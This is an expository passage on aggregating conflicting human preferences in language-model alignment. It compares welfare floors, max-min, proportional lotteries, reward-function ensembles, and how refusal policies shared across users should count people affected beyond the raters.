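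Welfare floors are a compromise between maximizing average welfare and max-min. Wojtowicz and colleagues maximize average welfare while keeping everyone at or above a chosen minimum, and prove that this is the same as giving extra weight to the people who would otherwise fall below it. The highest floor that everyone can reach gives max-min. In their data from 2,387 people on language-model responses, the policy with the highest average welfare, RLHF and random dictatorship each left some people worse off than a coin flip would. Floors prevented this, but average welfare fell as the floor rose, mainly because of a small number of people who needed protection. A moderate floor seems easier to defend than max-min because it rules out serious harm without letting one small group determine the policy.

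### Representing disagreement in proportion

Another objection to choosing the highest average is that a slim majority can decide everything, as under RLHF and NLHF with no KL limit. In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) propose that each response's probability be at least some fraction α of the share of raters who like it best. Random dictatorship achieves α = 1, but it requires raters' first choices, which can't be determined from win rates.

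Kim and colleagues' rule uses each response's lowest win rate against any other response. Everyone who ranks a response first also prefers it to each rival, so its share of first choices can't exceed this rate. The rule picks each response with probability proportional to this upper limit. In the 55/45 example the limits are 0.55, 0.45 and 0, so the lottery is the same as random dictatorship. In the sorting-function example, the limit is 2/3 for pseudocode and 1/3 for each program. Pseudocode therefore gets 40 percent of the probability although nobody ranks it first, and each program gets 20 percent instead of the 33 percent it would get under random dictatorship. Kim and colleagues prove that no rule based only on win rates can guarantee α above 2/m, which is 2 percent for 100 responses.

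In a test on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, the rule achieved an α of 0.49, compared with 0 for RLHF and NLHF. But its recommendations beat a randomly chosen film only 60 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent for RLHF. In another test, which trained a small language model to name favorite colors, the rule's win rate against the original model was 62 percent, compared with 86 percent for DPO, and its α was only 0.09. A setting in the rule lets the developer trade proportionality for a higher win rate. These figures don't show the loss in average welfare, which depends on how much people disliked the less popular choices.

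Proportionality makes most sense for recommendations or questions of opinion, where a model that always gave the majority's view would hide other views from millions of people. It does little to help a minority get useful answers. In the 90/10 example, it raises each minority member's utility from 0 to 0.1 and lowers each majority member's by the same amount, so total losses are nine times total gains.

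A developer can also train several reward functions instead of putting all the disagreement into one lottery. Brodkey and colleagues describe a 2025 method by Daniel Halpern and co-authors that learns such a set without group labels. For every pair of responses, the share of reward functions that score one response higher should match the share of raters who prefer it. In the 55/45 example, 11 functions with the programmers' ranking and nine with the beginners' would match every win rate.

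Such a collection preserves the disagreement, but someone must still choose which function to use for each request. If the developer picks one at random each time, the result in this example is the same as random dictatorship. If users can choose the function that suits them, everyone can get a utility of 1. The utilitarian reply therefore applies to the random pick, since letting users choose could raise average utility. But matching win rates doesn't guarantee useful choices. In the earlier example, raters divided over tone split evenly on every pair, and a collection divided over length would match those win rates equally well, so users who disagree about formality would be offered a choice between long and short answers.

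### Behavior that users have to share

Separate responses are impossible when one decision affects several people. Wojtowicz and colleagues study kidney allocation, where a model ranks patients and a single organ can't go to every rater's preferred recipient. A public notice or shared summary also has only one text for all its readers. The problem is milder for default settings, which are needed because a model has no information about a new user. If she can easily change the setting, the only harm from a poor default is the effort of changing it.

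A refusal policy has to be shared because it protects people other than the user. If a model let each group choose its own policy on helping with fraud, the people most likely to commit fraud could choose the most permissive one, and their victims would have no say. Lotteries don't solve this either, because users can repeat a request. If a model helps with a forbidden request 10 percent of the time, a user who tries 20 times has an 88 percent chance of getting help at least once.

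Without lotteries, several alternatives to average welfare stop working. If 90 percent of people want the model to refuse a request and 10 percent want it to help, either policy leaves one side with nothing. With the utilities from the table, the two policies tie under max-min, neither meets a floor of 0.2, and proportional representation is impossible. Average welfare is still higher under refusal, but raters' utilities include the harm to a victim only to the extent that raters care about it. A developer who uses average welfare to set a refusal policy therefore has to count everyone the response would affect, including people who never use the model.
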